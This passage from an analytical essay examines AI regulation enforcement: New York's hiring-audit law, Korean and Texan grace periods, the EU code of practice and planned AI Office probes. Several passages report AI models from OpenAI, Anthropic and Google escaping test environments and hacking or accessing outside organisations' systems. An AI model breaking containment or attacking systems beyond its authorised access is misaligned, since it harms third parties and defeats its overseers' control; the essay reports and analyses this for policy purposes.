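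An employer that ignores the law therefore runs little risk. The maximum penalty for one continuing breach is $547,500 a year. If the chance of paying it is 1%, the expected penalty is $5,475. But publishing an audit costs money and may give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes firms that stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city had not taken action against anyone. These were probably the most cautious firms, which may not be the ones with the most biased software.

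### What a published bias audit can miss

The audits show how far documents fall short of a real test. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

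An audit under the New York law compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. American agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. Most published audits report ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could fall below 0.8 if the audits accounted for applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

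Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selects 25 of them. If half of these people were women and all 25 successful applicants were men, the tool actually selected 75 of 150 men and 45 of 150 women. The true ratio would be 0.6, but a regulator that reads only the published summary would see 0.9.

The city's rules also do not specify whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. They also leave open what access the auditor needs and how to interpret the results. The EU will need answers to the same questions before its own recruitment rules apply in December 2027.

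The AI Act gives national authorities some advantages over New York's department. It binds developers of recruitment software as well as employers, whereas the New York law binds only employers and employment agencies. An authority can therefore start with a few suppliers, as the ICO did with cookie banners, and demand their test data. It can also ask the largest employers in writing whether they rank applicants with software. A false answer carries its own fine, which partly solves the problem of employers quietly deciding that the law does not apply to them.

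### Grace periods in Korea and cure periods in Texas

Some AI laws require regulators to begin gently. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. The Texas AI law took effect the same month and gives a company 60 days to fix a breach before the state's attorney general can sue. Korea's grace period ends on a fixed date for everybody, while the Texas cure period starts again with each new case.

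The record in data protection supports a grace period followed by checks, like the six months the CNIL gave websites before it began testing their cookie banners.

A permanent cure period is riskier because it removes the penalty for waiting. Suppose a firm earns €10,000 a month from a breach and the regulator first writes to it after two years. If the firm then fixes the breach within the cure period, it keeps €240,000 and pays nothing. A regulator could reduce this problem by checking many firms quickly, but small regulators often can't.

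The EU also gave developers of general-purpose models a grace period of one year before the Commission could fine them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls supervision during that year "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents such developers, so this is a view from the industry's side.

Even a duty as simple as publishing a summary of training data had modest results. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many developers had published little or nothing by late August 2026. The Commission then wrote to more than 30 AI companies, in effect the first sweep under the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the companies included developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company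 does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

### The code of practice as a negotiated instrument

The code of practice resembles an undertaking by a whole industry. Independent experts drafted it with comments from AI companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission approved it. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties, and one that does not must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that they have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

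The code's main benefit for a small regulator is that it turns some technical questions into factual ones. It takes specialists to judge whether a model is safe, but a lawyer can establish from records whether and when its developer reassessed the risks after an incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether companies are keeping these commitments.

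The first signs are mixed. OpenAI notified the EU when its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. But Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an earlier incident in May. In that incident, its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in May, so the episode shows how a firm behaved when it had made a promise but faced no penalty.

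The data protection undertakings that held up best listed specific actions with dates. Much of the code instead leaves developers to decide what counts as an acceptable risk. That may be unavoidable while the science is still developing, but it makes it harder to prove that a developer has broken a promise.

Britain's DPA has negotiated with AI developers under data protection law. After it called for evidence, ten leading firms committed to improve their practices (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that they have "made, or committed to make" changes. As with the recruitment audits, we can't tell from the total how much has changed, because it combines changes with promises.

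### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first large cases will probably concern AI agents that broke out of tests. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

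On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Two days later Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

In about five months, the Office has moved up the enforcement pyramid in order, from cooperation to voluntary documents to binding requests. The Irish inquiries show that the slow stages, investigation and appeals, come next.

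Two cases of this kind would test whether a small unit can take on dominant firms. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. At 200 working days each, they have 8,000 days a year. Two cases at 500 days each, the figure assumed earlier for a contested case, would use an eighth of one year's time. If the companies fought every step and each case took 2,000 days, the two would use half. The same staff also have to evaluate new models and read incident reports.

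The Commission must also show that the law applies. It told Soares that developers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this view, a developer that fails to contain a model in testing has failed to manage risk, even if no one has sold the model.

Several lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, centered on when a company places something on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before then. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent's accidental escape is hard to describe as such testing, because the developer never meant to test it there.

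The text supports both readings, so only a court can settle the question. The Garante's fine on OpenAI shows the danger of building a first case on a disputed power, since a court annulled it on that ground alone. The Commission could lower this risk by including breaches that depend less on the disputed point, such as a safety framework that did not match how the company handled models already on sale. But if the Commission wins on the wider point, the ruling will bind every developer, which a small regulator could never achieve case by case.

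A win might still change little. The AI Office's strongest powers are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and these may have little effect on a model still in testing, because it is not on the market. Pandit noted that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and switched to another.

### What is different about AI

Because there are few frontier developers, the AI Office deals with the same companies at every major release. This gives it the repeated contact that the enforcement pyramid assumes and that most DPAs lack. It also has less need to deter firms it will never inspect.

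Because AI products change quickly, an order has to name a practice that lasts longer than any one product, such as how the company isolates its models during tests.

How far the record carries over depends mostly on how severe the possible harm is. Data protection authorities usually issue fines after the damage is done, which works tolerably when the damage is a leaked customer file but fails when the damage could be far greater than any fine.

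Suppose a developer with yearly sales of €20 billion can save €50 million by cutting short its safety tests. This adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs the public €100 billion, so the expected harm is €1 billion. The highest fine, at 3% of sales, is €600 million. If the regulator acts only after an accident, the developer's expected fine is 1% of €600 million, or €6 million, which is far less than it saves. If the regulator checks the tests and has a 10% chance of catching the shortcut, the expected fine rises to €60 million, which is more than the developer saves. These figures are assumptions, and a large accident would also ruin the developer's reputation. But they show why a regulator facing severe harm has to find breaches before anyone gets hurt, which takes the access and specialists that DPAs mostly lacked.

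Many national authorities are new to the work, which is a further handicap. New York's department struggled with an unfamiliar subject even though it was an established enforcer of consumer and labour law.

### Is persuasion first acceptable when one failure could be catastrophic?

Supporters of persuasion can point out that the developers have most of the information. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents themselves, and in September Google did the same after a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies during a test. If regulators fine every disclosure, developers may investigate and report less. The AI Office also does not yet know enough to write detailed orders, and a badly designed order could lead companies to work on the wrong safeguard.

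The AI industry may also be more open to persuasion than Meta was over advertising. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals has good reason to welcome a regulator that asks the same of all of them.

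Critics of persuasion can reply that these statements are easy to make. In the data protection cases, firms made cheap changes when a regulator asked, but made expensive ones only when a serious threat was close. Months of extra testing are expensive, and Gori told Soares that developers still face strong competitive pressure to move quickly.

A more basic objection is that tit for tat depends on repeated rounds. A regulator that cooperates first accepts that some firms will exploit it once, because it can punish them in the next round. After a catastrophe there may be no next round in which punishment is useful, and a cure period does not help when the harm is irreversible.

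A success rate that is excellent for cookies can be poor for catastrophic risks. In Britain's sweep, 96% of the failing websites were eventually corrected. Suppose persuasion worked equally well on the developers of 20 dangerous models, each of which needed a safeguard before release. The chance that all 20 would add it is only 44%, so at least one model would probably be released without it. Most such releases might still cause no disaster, but the regulator would be relying on luck to avoid one.

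Acting first also has risks, because wrongly suspending an AI service harms millions of users and the businesses that depend on it, and the regulator may lose in court. These risks vary a great deal with what the regulator orders. Pandit suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. If the model is still in testing, such an order would take nothing away from the public, and a mistaken one would delay the developer somewhat. Persuasion is much easier to defend when the dispute is over a missing training-data summary, because a few more months without one will not cause irreversible harm.
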